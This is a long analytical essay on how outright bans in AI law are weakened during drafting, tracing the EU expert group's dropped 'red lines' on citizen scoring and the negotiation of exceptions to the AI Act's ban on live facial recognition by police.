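# How bright-line prohibitions survive or erode in the drafting of AI rules

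## What a bright-line prohibition is and how to measure whether it survives

A bright-line prohibition, or red line, is a rule that forbids a described act outright, such as "No vehicles on the bridge." Whoever applies it decides only whether the act took place, without weighing costs against benefits in each case. A standard, such as "No unreasonable use of the bridge," sets a test, and someone else, usually a judge or a regulator, works out later what the test requires.

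People who draft rules for AI often begin with a short list of red lines, such as letting machines choose whom to kill, scoring citizens or tracking faces in public. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of red lines to the laws of war, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines are all based on the claim that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed.

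Prohibitions are now fairly common in AI law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 of them. They cluster in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice, where older law already forbade the conduct and settled who must obey and who enforces the rules. Lawmakers can cover the AI version by amending that law rather than creating a new regime. Bans on capabilities, meaning what a model can do rather than what a person does with it, have no such precedent in domestic AI law and appear in only a handful of places.

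A count of the bans in force doesn't show how they changed during drafting. Most go through several drafts, and a ban can lose most of its content while keeping its name.

### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts decide what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because the drafters must study a whole class of conduct in advance. A standard takes less work to write but is harder to follow and apply, because people have to guess what a court will decide, and the court then has to do the study that the drafters skipped.

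Whether a rule is worth the work of drafting it depends largely on how often the conduct comes up. In an invented example, working out where police may point face-matching cameras takes 1,000 extra hours of study up front, and each dispute takes 10 hours longer under a standard than under a rule. After 100 disputes, the rule has saved as much time as the study took. If only three disputes ever arise, the study was mostly a waste. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on the law when they can easily find out what it requires, so conduct tracks a published rule better than a standard whose content is settled after the act. This seems a decent reason to want a rule even for rare conduct when no court can undo the harm.

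Rules can also cover too much or too little. A ban on face-matching cameras in stations does both if it stops a search for a lost child but allows a system that recognises people by their walk. But Kaplow separates the timing question from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can have one line or forty sub-clauses and still be a rule. A drafter who dislikes how much a ban covers may therefore be able to add detail instead of replacing the ban with a standard, though detail has its own drawbacks.

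### Why an unqualified line is easier to agree on

The argument for keeping the line simple comes from the study of war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that enemies who can barely communicate settle on limits by converging on whatever option stands out to both of them, when each knows that it also stands out to the other. He called such options focal points. For example, two people who must divide $100 without speaking can both pick 50–50, and two commanders who need somewhere to stop can both pick the river.

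Schelling's main example is poison gas, which the armies of the Second World War mostly did not use on the battlefield, even without much of a formal agreement. Allowing "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. Gas could have been limited to use against soldiers, by the defending side or after a warning, and Schelling grants that some such limits might have made sense or been more even-handed. But neither side could guess which limit the other would choose, whereas there is only one "no gas". He reasoned the same way about nuclear weapons, where no limit on size or target is as obvious as not using them at all. On this view, workable limits differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree.

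Drafters of AI rules can talk to each other, unlike the players in Schelling's silent games. Schelling thought that the same pull also operates in open negotiation, though less strongly, because each side still needs some reason to expect the other to stop conceding at a particular point. He argued this by analogy with the games and did not test it directly. He also observed that people may respect a limit partly because, once it breaks, they cannot be sure of finding another in time. If this also applies to draft laws, a prohibition may erode because a negotiator who has granted one exception has a harder time explaining why a second is out of the question.

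The history of arms control partly fits this. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts from antiquity to the present and found that complete bans on a weapon have largely succeeded. Rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early twentieth-century limits on submarines and aerial bombing, broke down in wartime as states moved on to prohibited targets. But they also judge that military value matters most in whether states want a limit, and many of the successful bans cover weapons that were not very effective. Simple bans may have lasted partly because few armies wanted the banned weapons. Complicated rules also worked for a time between the United States and the Soviet Union, where only two parties had to agree and the rules governed peacetime stockpiles and deployments.

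### The case against bright lines

Simple rules become less effective over time when their drafters misjudge the technology. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 correctly expected problems with gas, expanding bullets and weapons dropped from balloons. They banned projectiles filled with gas but overlooked gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. They also banned expanding bullets in war, but police and people defending themselves later used them routinely. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on a new technology works better when it targets a weapon's purpose than when it relies on technical details that may change.

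AI makes this harder because it is a general-purpose technology with unclear boundaries. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas". A usable red line has to name a particular application, but the more exactly it describes that application, the sooner a new technique may fall outside it. If the description is loose, it also covers uses that almost everyone wants to keep, and each of those gives somebody a reasonable case for an exception.

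### Four drafting settings

How a ban fares depends in part on who holds the pen and who can block the result.

An advisory expert group is a panel of academics, company staff and campaigners appointed by a government or the European Commission to write guidelines. They argue over drafts until most members agree to sign. The guidelines aren't binding, but legislators may borrow from them later.

EU legislation starts with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt their own version. Negotiators from all three then agree on a final text in meetings closed to the public, called trilogues. They usually work from a table with the three versions side by side and a fourth column for the compromise. Parliament and the Council must then approve the result.

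Treaty talks often run by consensus, which means the participants adopt a text only if none of them objects. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for the talks on autonomous weapons, has 128 parties and works this way. Any one of them can block a text, which gives the chair a reason to remove whatever the most reluctant state will not accept.

In a US state legislature, a member introduces a bill and committees amend it. Both chambers must then pass the same wording (Nebraska has only one chamber), and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislatures generally publish each version of a bill, so an outsider can date each change fairly well. Conversations with lobbyists and the governor's office are much harder to see.

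### The EU AI Act and its risk categories

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a single law that covers AI systems in nearly all sectors and sorts their uses by risk. It prohibits a short list of practices. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, are lawful if the companies and agencies involved meet duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A third category carries lighter transparency duties, such as making sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most other uses carry few or no new duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large systems that developers can adapt to many tasks.

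*Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) recounts that the Commission compared policy options by their expected costs and benefits and chose a law that confined mandatory requirements to high-risk applications. Scholars therefore describe the Act as a hybrid that pursues rights-based aims through a risk-based mechanism. Flat bans fit a little awkwardly in this structure, because a negotiator who finds a ban too broad can always propose listing the practice as high-risk instead of arguing to leave it unregulated.

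### Five survival measures

*A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom) gave political scientists a syntax for breaking down rules, norms and shared strategies. *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation* (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to EU law. The syntax has five slots: the actor, the "must" or "shall", the act, the condition and the "or else". In the rule "citizens must sort their recycling before putting out the trash or pay a fine", the citizens are the actor, sorting is the act, "before putting out the trash" is the condition and the fine is the "or else".

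The five survival measures adapt this grammar to a ban that moves from draft to draft:

- what conduct the ban covers
- which actors it binds
- what exceptions it has
- how strong its verb is
- what legal status the text has

Legal status replaces the "or else", since drafts often deal with penalties elsewhere and a recommendation has none. Under the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), a rule with no stated condition applies "under all conditions", so a ban is flat when it states no condition.

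Counting sentences won't show whether a ban survives, because a drafter can leave the core sentence alone and remove its effect two articles later. To measure how dense EU regulation is across some 120,000 documents, Brandsma and colleagues looked only for an actor, a "must" or "shall" and an act. They noticed that EU law often puts conditions and sanctions in separate sentences, and they set those sentences aside. That is sensible for their purpose but would miss a great deal when tracking a ban.

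The verb isn't a reliable sign of a bright-line prohibition either. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act words its prohibitions with "shall not". One of the paper's examples is the rule that an importer shall not sell a faulty high-risk system until it conforms to the law, which is grammatically a prohibition but in practice a condition of sale.

In an invented example of how the measures work, a bill has an article headed "Prohibited practices" that reads "No public body shall score citizens." Each of the five edits that follow builds on the one before.

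| Measure | Text after the edit | What the edit frees |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No public body shall score citizens' general trustworthiness. | Scores for a single purpose, such as fraud risk |
| Actors | No national ministry shall score citizens' general trustworthiness. | Cities, police forces, schools |
| Exceptions | No national ministry shall score citizens' general trustworthiness, except where necessary for public safety or to prevent fraud. | Most of the reasons a ministry would give for scoring anyone |
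| Verb | National ministries should avoid scoring citizens' general trustworthiness, except where necessary for public safety or to prevent fraud. | Ministries that consider the advice and go ahead |
| Legal status | The same sentence, in a guidance note instead of the bill | Whatever remained: no court can enforce it as law |

A draft can keep the heading "Prohibited practices" through every revision while the prohibition under it weakens. By the final version, a city can rank its tenants by trustworthiness without breaking any rule, and a ministry that does the same for no reason has only gone against a recommendation.

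The third edit lists a permitted case, but it also brings back the case-by-case weighing that the ban was there to avoid, because "necessary" is a standard. An edit to another article can have the same effect as any of these. For example, a scope exclusion ("this law does not apply to national security") would exempt the intelligence services from the ban without changing the ban's text.

Definitions can also limit what a ban covers. Scharre and Lamberth note that the landmine and cluster munition treaties open with a promise never to use the weapon under any circumstances, and put the complicated rules in the definition of the weapon. People can also try to exploit exceptions and definitions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) examines conduct designed to exploit the AI Act's exemptions, and looks to later technical standards to narrow some of them, for example by specifying what a developer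 must release to qualify as open-source. What a ban covers may therefore depend on documents written after the law passes.

The five measures describe a rule's text, not whether anyone obeys it, and they do not add up to a single score. Scharre and Lamberth find that legal status has had little or no bearing on whether arms control works: states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, because they mainly feared retaliation in kind. That reasoning applies much less within a country, because a citizen scored by a ministry cannot deter it by threatening to do the same and needs a court that can apply binding law.

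### Who changed the draft

Comparing two drafts shows that a ban was narrowed, but rarely who narrowed it. Four kinds of evidence help identify who did, and some are much stronger than others.

Attributed amendments are the most direct evidence. If a named member or government proposed the exact words that later appear in the text, there is little doubt about what that participant wanted, but it may still be unclear whether the proposal made the difference, since several participants often ask for the same thing. Minutes can settle this when they record who objected and who gave way, but many official minutes record only the outcome. Leaked drafts fix the date of a change, sometimes to within days, but don't by themselves show who wrote it. Timing is the weakest evidence. If an industry group writes a letter in April and the ban is gone in May, the letter may have worked, but the drafters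 may have already decided to remove the ban, or a government may have privately made the same demand.

Confidence should rise when these line up, especially when the new text repeats unusual wording from someone's submission. It also helps to check what else the same participant asked for, because a lobby that got one of its twenty requests looks less powerful than that one success suggests. Participants' own accounts are useful but call for some caution, since losers have reasons to name a culprit and winners may like to claim credit.

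Even a complete set of drafts doesn't show bans that nobody proposed. A chair who expects one state to object under the consensus rule may never write the ban down, and the state then gets its way without a recorded objection. Histories of drafting will tend to miss this kind of influence, which may be the most effective kind, and to overstate the importance of recorded disputes.

The other difficulty is that a narrower ban may be a better one. Scharre and Lamberth review the work of Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who counts a narrow scope and a clear definition among the things that help a weapons ban succeed. The invented ban needed some narrowing from the start, because "No public body shall score citizens", read literally, would stop a state school from marking exams and a public hospital from ranking patients for a transplant. A cut on the conduct measure counts as erosion if it permits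 the harm the drafters set out to prevent, but the drafters may not have agreed on what that harm was.

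## Deletion: how the EU's expert group dropped the words "red lines", 2018–2019

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 outside experts. It asked the group to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy recommendations for the EU's institutions and member governments. Neither document would be binding. According to some of its members, the group began with a list of red lines for the guidelines and then dropped the term under pressure from industry. Less than three months after the guidelines came out, the group asked for a ban on scoring people on a mass scale.

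### The group and its rules

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, showed slides at the European Parliament in March 2019 that listed 23 members from companies, 19 academics and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, half the group, because they included lobbying associations. They found only four experts in ethics. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

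Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission but writes in her own name, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it worked by consensus and would have voted only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Nobody did, so the critics signed too, although according to the first page of the guidelines, members don't necessarily agree with every statement in them.

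Smuha argues that consensus stopped any one camp from imposing its views on the rest. Consensus probably also made a phrase easier to remove than to keep, as in treaty talks. If so, the exact number of industry seats matters less than how many members were willing to hold out.

### What changed in the published texts

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it during a consultation. The final text followed on 8 April 2019 and is on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* page.

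The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already had a section headed "Critical concerns raised by AI", so if "critical concerns" replaced "red lines", it did so in earlier working drafts. The group warned in that section that its members disagreed about how far the listed practices raised concerns, and that it might later shorten the list.

The clearest prohibition in the draft was in a different section, on citizens' rights: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The final guidelines don't have this sentence. In the section on concerns, the group replaced the rule with a standard, writing that scoring "should only be used if there is a clear justification" and if it is proportionate and fair.

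The new scoring passage was tougher in other ways. The draft had raised concerns about public authorities that rate people's general moral character, and the final version added private actors. It also called for a way to challenge and correct a score where people cannot opt out.

The changes on identification also weakened the text in one respect and strengthened it in another. Under the draft's heading "Identification without Consent", the group wrote that where neither existing law nor "the protection of core values" clearly justified automatic identification, the default assumption should be that the person had not consented. In the final version, the group changed the heading to "Identifying and tracking individuals with AI" and dropped the default assumption. But it also required a clear basis in existing law, so an appeal to core values was no longer enough. Neither version ruled out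 facial recognition, and both gave fraud and terrorist financing as cases where identifying people may be desirable.

On covert AI, meaning systems that people mistake for humans, the draft said that a person "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a machine. The final version said that people "should always know". Both versions also gave developers the easier option of making people "able to request and validate" the fact, so a chatbot could meet the guideline by disclosing that it is a machine only when someone asks.

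Neither version called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the draft, the group warned of an uncontrollable arms race but noted that such weapons might reduce collateral damage. It also backed a September 2018 European Parliament resolution calling for a common, legally binding position on human control. The group kept the warning and its support for the resolution in the final guidelines, again leaving any prohibition to others.

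The passage on long-term risks lost the most. The draft named artificial consciousness, AI systems that make and act on their own moral judgements, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. The final version has a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns. It mentions the examples only in a footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section had disappeared completely, which slightly overstates the cut.

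The group also moved the list from the draft's first chapter, where it appeared with the ethical principles, to the end of the final guidelines, alongside examples of the good that AI can do.

The group did add one restriction. Commenters had asked what to do when principles conflict, and a new passage on trade-offs states that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that no one may balance them against other goals. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on the system "should not proceed in that form". This is a prohibition of sorts, but it names no practice, and the people who want to build the system decide whether it applies to them. Metzinger was right that the guidelines put no specific practice off limits, but given this passage, he went too far when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles remained.

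### What members say happened

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. He said industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. In an April 2019 article in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he added that Ala-Pietilä had first asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and that members who wanted a "positive vision" had joined industry in opposing "red lines".

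Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave a similar account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope, had played down the risks of AI and made sure that the words "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta, and they report that Ala-Pietilä did not reply.

The texts support part of Metzinger's account. All four practices on his list reappear in the December draft as critical concerns, as one would expect if the group had kept the list and changed the label. One of his slides also says the guidelines should cover red lines, though this evidence comes from Metzinger himself. The group probably planned to include red lines and then dropped them.

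The evidence about who was responsible is weaker, because it rests on the word of two members who lost the argument, with no supporting minutes or attributed amendment. Their accounts agree, and Pachl was specific enough to invite a denial. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish researcher Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with passages the group did not adopt, shared Metzinger's disappointment but gave no separate account of who had objected.

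Industry doesn't seem to have been responsible for every cut. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term risks stayed in. Smuha confirms that members argued about these risks until the last hour of the last meeting. She writes that people often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial points, such as long-term risks and the principle that AI should do good. She doesn't mention red lines, so her account doesn't contradict Metzinger's.

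### What the group asked for in June 2019

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* on 26 June 2019. The founders of the organisation ALLAI had contributed to the document, and ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* picked out the group's most striking proposals. The list began with a ban on AI-enabled mass-scale scoring of individuals, followed by calls to refrain from "disproportionate and mass surveillance" and to counter commercial surveillance.

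The group also wanted a rule on covert AI. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) describes "mandatory self-identification", which would require anyone who deploys an AI system to disclose that it isn't human. This would close the gap in the guidelines that let a chatbot disclose this only when asked. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reports that the experts also spoke out against lethal weapons.

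Only the scoring proposal is clearly a new bright-line prohibition. "Disproportionate" is a standard, and "counter" describes a policy aim. The disclosure rule is a duty, although it has much the same effect as a ban on covert AI. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* notes that the group asked the Commission to develop specific criteria for red lines, which postponed the job Metzinger says he and Bergmann had been given.

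Critics weren't satisfied. Fanny Hidvegi, a group member from the digital rights organisation Access Now, wanted clear safeguards, red lines and enforcement instead of a push for more AI in every sector. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, faulted the group for paying too little attention to who holds power over data and computing infrastructure. A news report that Access Now reposted as *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* pointed out that companies already used similar methods to track employees' productivity, and it was unclear whether the group wanted to ban that too.

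### Why June differed from April

The group's make-up can't explain the difference by itself, because the same group, with the same share of industry members, produced both documents.

The intended readers probably mattered more. The guidelines were for companies as well as public bodies, and the group planned to let organisations endorse them publicly. A company that endorsed a red line would have been limiting itself, at least in the public's eyes. The recommendations were for governments, and a ban on scoring citizens would have little effect on most companies. The wording fits this explanation, since the recommendations use "ban" and "refrain" for practices associated with states but only "counter" for commercial surveillance. The disclosure rule fits less well because companies would have to follow it.

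The group had also planned from the start to deal with law separately. In the December draft, it wrote that it would discuss any need for new regulation in its second document. This was before the public criticism of the guidelines, so the June proposals can't simply have been a response to it. But the plan doesn't explain why the group removed the sentence on government scoring, since voluntary guidelines can still include absolute prohibitions, as the draft did.

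Public criticism may have helped. Metzinger and Access Now both attacked the guidelines after they came out in April, and Access Now believes that the June document took up some of its concerns. The timing is consistent with this, since Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 and had not resumed it when the guidelines appeared. But Hidvegi could have made the same arguments inside the group, and her influence can't be distinguished from outside pressure by timing alone.

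A change of drafters is another possible explanation. Pachl, a consumer advocate who had wanted red lines, now shared responsibility for drafting the recommendations. But she shared it with Bonefeld-Dahl, who did not block the scoring ban either. The different readers and the planned split between ethics and law seem to explain most of the change, and criticism perhaps made the proposals somewhat stronger.

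### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger called the guidelines a case of "ethics washing", which he defined as organising ethical debates to delay, prevent or replace regulation. In extracts from his article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *Expert commentary*, he described the text as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also called it the best in the world on the subject.

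Smuha disagreed with the charge. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so she thought anyone who objected to that should have complained to the Commission, not the group. The final text makes clear that the guidelines are no substitute for regulation, and a small legal task force went through it to remove anything that suggested otherwise. She pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI, that nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones, and that in June the group asked the EU to explore binding rules on the concerns listed in the guidelines. She also valued the guidelines for turning abstract principles into an assessment list that organisations could test in practice.

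Whether this was ethics washing by Metzinger's definition depends on motive, which is hard to establish from the documents, but delay is easier to check. The suspension of the talks on law suited Digitaleurope, which according to Klöver and Fanta saw little need for stricter rules. But the group had promised in its draft to publish the recommendations in May 2019 or "mid-2019", and they appeared in late June, so the direct delay was a few weeks at most. Smuha's case is stronger on delay, but it does less to answer Metzinger's complaint about content, because the guidelines could have named forbidden practices without holding up any law.

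### Scoring the outcome

Citizen scoring is the easiest item to follow through all three documents.

| Measure | Draft, December 2018 | Guidelines, April 2019 | Recommendations, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Systematic scoring of citizens | Scoring in general, with most concern about ratings of moral character | Mass-scale scoring of individuals |
| Actors | Government | Public authorities and private actors | None named |
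| Exceptions | None in the sentence itself | Any scoring that is clearly justified, proportionate and fair | None stated |
| Verb | "should never" | "should only be used if" | "ban" |
| Legal status | Draft of voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines | Non-binding advice to lawmakers |

The April guidelines covered more actors than the draft, but they allowed more exceptions and used a weaker verb, which together ended the prohibition. The June recommendations restored it as a request. None of the three documents made scoring unlawful. The AI Act later banned a more narrowly defined form of it.

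## Exceptions: the EU ban on live facial recognition by police

The EU AI Act forbids police to use live remote biometric identification in places open to the public. The technology identifies people at a distance, usually by their faces, by comparing camera images with a database while the people are still there. The ban has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to respond to urgent threats such as a terrorist attack, and to look for people suspected of any of a fixed list of serious crimes.

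Drafts, leaks and minutes cover most of the ban's history, from a leaked policy paper in January 2020 to the published law in July 2024. The exceptions were already in the Commission's first official draft of the law. The Council tried to add to them and the European Parliament tried to delete them. The negotiators settled on a tighter version of the Commission's text.

### The moratorium of January 2020

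In January 2020 journalists obtained a draft of the Commission's White Paper on AI, which set out policy options ahead of legislation. One was a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places. Eurasia Review's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’* quotes the passage on the ban, which would have covered public and private actors for a fixed period, for example three to five years, while officials worked out how to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* reports possible exceptions for security projects and for research and development. "Security projects" could have included a lot of police work.

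The final White Paper, published on 19 February 2020, had no moratorium. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) linked this to concerns stakeholders raised straight after the leak. But Commission officials already opposed the idea when they wrote the draft. Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, reported that the moratorium was not among the three options they recommended. The officials thought a moratorium "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology" and preferred to rely on existing data protection law. The objections may only have confirmed a decision the Commission was going to make anyway.

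### A different ban in the leaked draft law

The Commission then drafted a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. A version leaked on 13 April 2021, eight days before the official one came out. Hervé Causse's *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021) reproduces the leaked text.

This version banned the use of AI for "indiscriminate surveillance", meaning surveillance of everyone rather than particular people. But the ban did not apply if a law authorised the surveillance and public authorities carried it out to protect public security, with appropriate safeguards. Since governments are most able to watch everyone, this exception removed most of what the ban covered.

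The draft required a licence for facial recognition in public places, in a chapter separate from the list of bans. A data protection authority had to approve the use, after publishing a summary of the plan and allowing at least 15 working days for public comments. The drafters had put some further optional limits in square brackets: only for serious crime and terrorism, only six hours a day, and only in 30% of a local area. The licence requirement applied to shops as well as police, and to recordings as well as live images.

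Two days after the leak, members of the European Parliament told the Commission in a letter, published by Patrick Breyer (2021), that they were happy to see the draft address mass surveillance. By 21 April, the draft no longer contained the ban on indiscriminate surveillance. The leaked text still had undecided wording and a reminder to double-check the recitals (the numbered paragraphs of reasons at the start of an EU law), so the Commission had probably replaced it well before the leak.

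### The Commission's three exceptions

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 put live identification on the list of prohibited practices for the first time. Police could not use it in publicly accessible spaces "unless and in as far as such use is strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a terrorist attack
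- finding, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrator or suspect of a crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years and is one of the 32 types of offence in the EU's arrest warrant law

A court or an independent administrative authority had to approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police could start without approval and request it during or after the use, with no deadline. The exceptions applied only in member states that passed their own laws allowing them, and each state could choose which of the three purposes to allow.

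The exceptions were much narrower than in the leaked draft, because three listed purposes had replaced "public security". But the Commission had also narrowed the ban itself to cover only the police and other bodies with police powers. The ban left out searches in recordings, which the Commission listed as high-risk instead. The Commission had also dropped the public comment period and the optional limits on hours and area. A stadium would no longer need a licence to use live facial recognition on visitors as they entered, although data protection law still restricted the practice.

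The Commission's proposed ban also covered only the use of these systems, while its other prohibitions covered sale and supply too. García Majado notes in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that the final law keeps this difference, and finds no clear reason for it. The proposed ban did not apply to Denmark and applied only partly to Ireland, because both have treaty opt-outs from EU justice law.

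The European Commission argued in the recitals that live identification could affect the private lives of a large part of the population, make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests. It judged in advance that the public interest outweighed these risks in the three listed situations, but still told courts to weigh the two again in each case by asking whether the use was necessary and proportionate. In Kaplow's terms, the list of purposes is a rule, and courts apply a standard when they decide each case.

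Officials seem to have been fairly open about this. Slides from 2021 in the Council of the European Union's files label three of the Act's prohibitions "absolute", but not the one on live identification.

Campaigners objected at once. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, complained in *EU artificial intelligence and human rights* that police could still use live identification in some circumstances. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argues in *AI Regulation* that with such broad exceptions "this 'prohibition' is actually an authorisation". This goes a bit too far, because the Commission wrote that the regulation was not meant to give police a legal basis for processing people's data, so the ban is complete in a country that passes no law of its own. But the group is right that the exceptions leave the real decision to national governments and legislatures.

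### The Council adds exceptions and Parliament removes them

The Council started to loosen the ban within months. Statewatch's *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement* quotes a progress report by Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021. According to the report, other bodies could now use the systems on behalf of the police, and the permitted purposes and the authorisation process "have been extended".

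The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, the member states wanted police, border and asylum authorities to be able to identify anyone who refused to give their identity during a check, or could not prove it. They also wanted prisons and border control areas not to count as public spaces. The exception for identity checks was a big departure from the Commission's exceptions, which were for finding particular people in serious cases, because police may stop almost anyone for an identity check.

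According to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the Council's exceptions also included threats to health, and the Council wanted to exclude national security from the whole Act. AlgorithmWatch's analysis appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*.

Governments differed on what to ban. Germany had been calling for a total ban on biometric recognition, but documents described in Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act biometrics use* show that it wanted to ban only live identification in public and allow searches in recordings.

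Parliament instead deleted all three exceptions, and the words that limited the ban to law enforcement, in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. García Majado identifies this as amendment 220 and notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, had also asked for a ban in every setting. García Majado finds Parliament's version more consistent than the Commission's. If live identification makes people feel watched and produces errors that nobody has time to correct, it also does so in a shopping centre or at a border, and the recitals give no reason why only police use is unacceptable.

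Parliament's version of the ban was the only one with no exceptions, so it needed no list of offences or authorisation procedure.

### Who asked for what in the final negotiations

By November 2023, some weeks before the last round of talks, the negotiators were discussing a trade in which Parliament would give up its flat ban on live identification by police in return for more bans on other uses of AI. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* describes a compromise in which police could use live identification for about ten kinds of crime, such as terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, if the maximum sentence was at least five years. Police would first have to register the use in a public EU database and assess its impact on fundamental rights.

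The Council's negotiations are better documented than the expert group's disputes of 2019 because journalists obtained minutes. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analyses more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. In late November 2023, the ambassadors of France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of offences, and several states wanted dozens more. Greece "demanded an explicit exclusion" for prisons and border zones.

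The evidence of company lobbying on this ban is thinner. La Quadrature du Net says that security industry lobbyists had long wanted the law to treat live and recorded images differently, which is plausible but is an opponent's account. In November 2023, France also warned that companies might move abroad if the EU did not permit wider use of the technologies. In the minutes, though, governments ask for the exceptions because they want their police to have them. Civil society groups lobbied too, and in a letter of 29 November that Amnesty International (2023) published, they called on the Council to accept a full ban.

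The final trilogue began on 6 December 2023. During the talks the Council presented a text headed "Prohibitions – final deal", which Henning published in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. It listed 19 kinds of offence and required a maximum sentence of at least four years. Only a court could authorise live facial recognition, and in urgent cases police had 48 hours to ask for authorisation. The text no longer included the exception for identity checks or the Commission's reference to missing children, although it still covered victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation.

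According to a note in Henning's text, its section on live identification drew on discussions with the other institutions, although the title makes the text sound like a list of what governments wanted. The states that had asked for dozens more offences had apparently lost or dropped that argument before the last round.

Parliament's team was divided. According to press reports that Henning cites, one of its two lead negotiators, the liberal Dragoș Tudorache, supported the Council's demands at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament. Her party governed Spain, which was chairing the Council and wanted a deal. The other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, opposed the demands, although he was also a Social Democrat. The team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions.

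An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators only started discussing the prohibitions at 6am, after talks had run all night and everyone was exhausted. Fatigue may have helped the side that had a complete text ready. They reached a deal on 9 December, and Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported that police could use live identification with court approval and for a strictly defined list of crimes.

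Several details became stricter between the Council's text and the final Act:

- The deadline in urgent cases fell from 48 hours to 24.
- The list of offences fell from 19 to 16, losing computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.
- The exception for crimes had allowed police to look for "a natural person" in connection with an investigation. It now requires "a person suspected of having committed a criminal offence", in the wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces.
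- Police can no longer postpone the impact assessment in an urgent case, only the registration.
- If the court refuses, police have to delete the images they collected as well as the results.

Other changes weakened the ban. The exception for finding missing people returned and now includes adults, and an independent administrative authority can again authorise use instead of a court. A recital in the final Act also excludes prisons and border control from "publicly accessible spaces", which gave Greece most of what it wanted.

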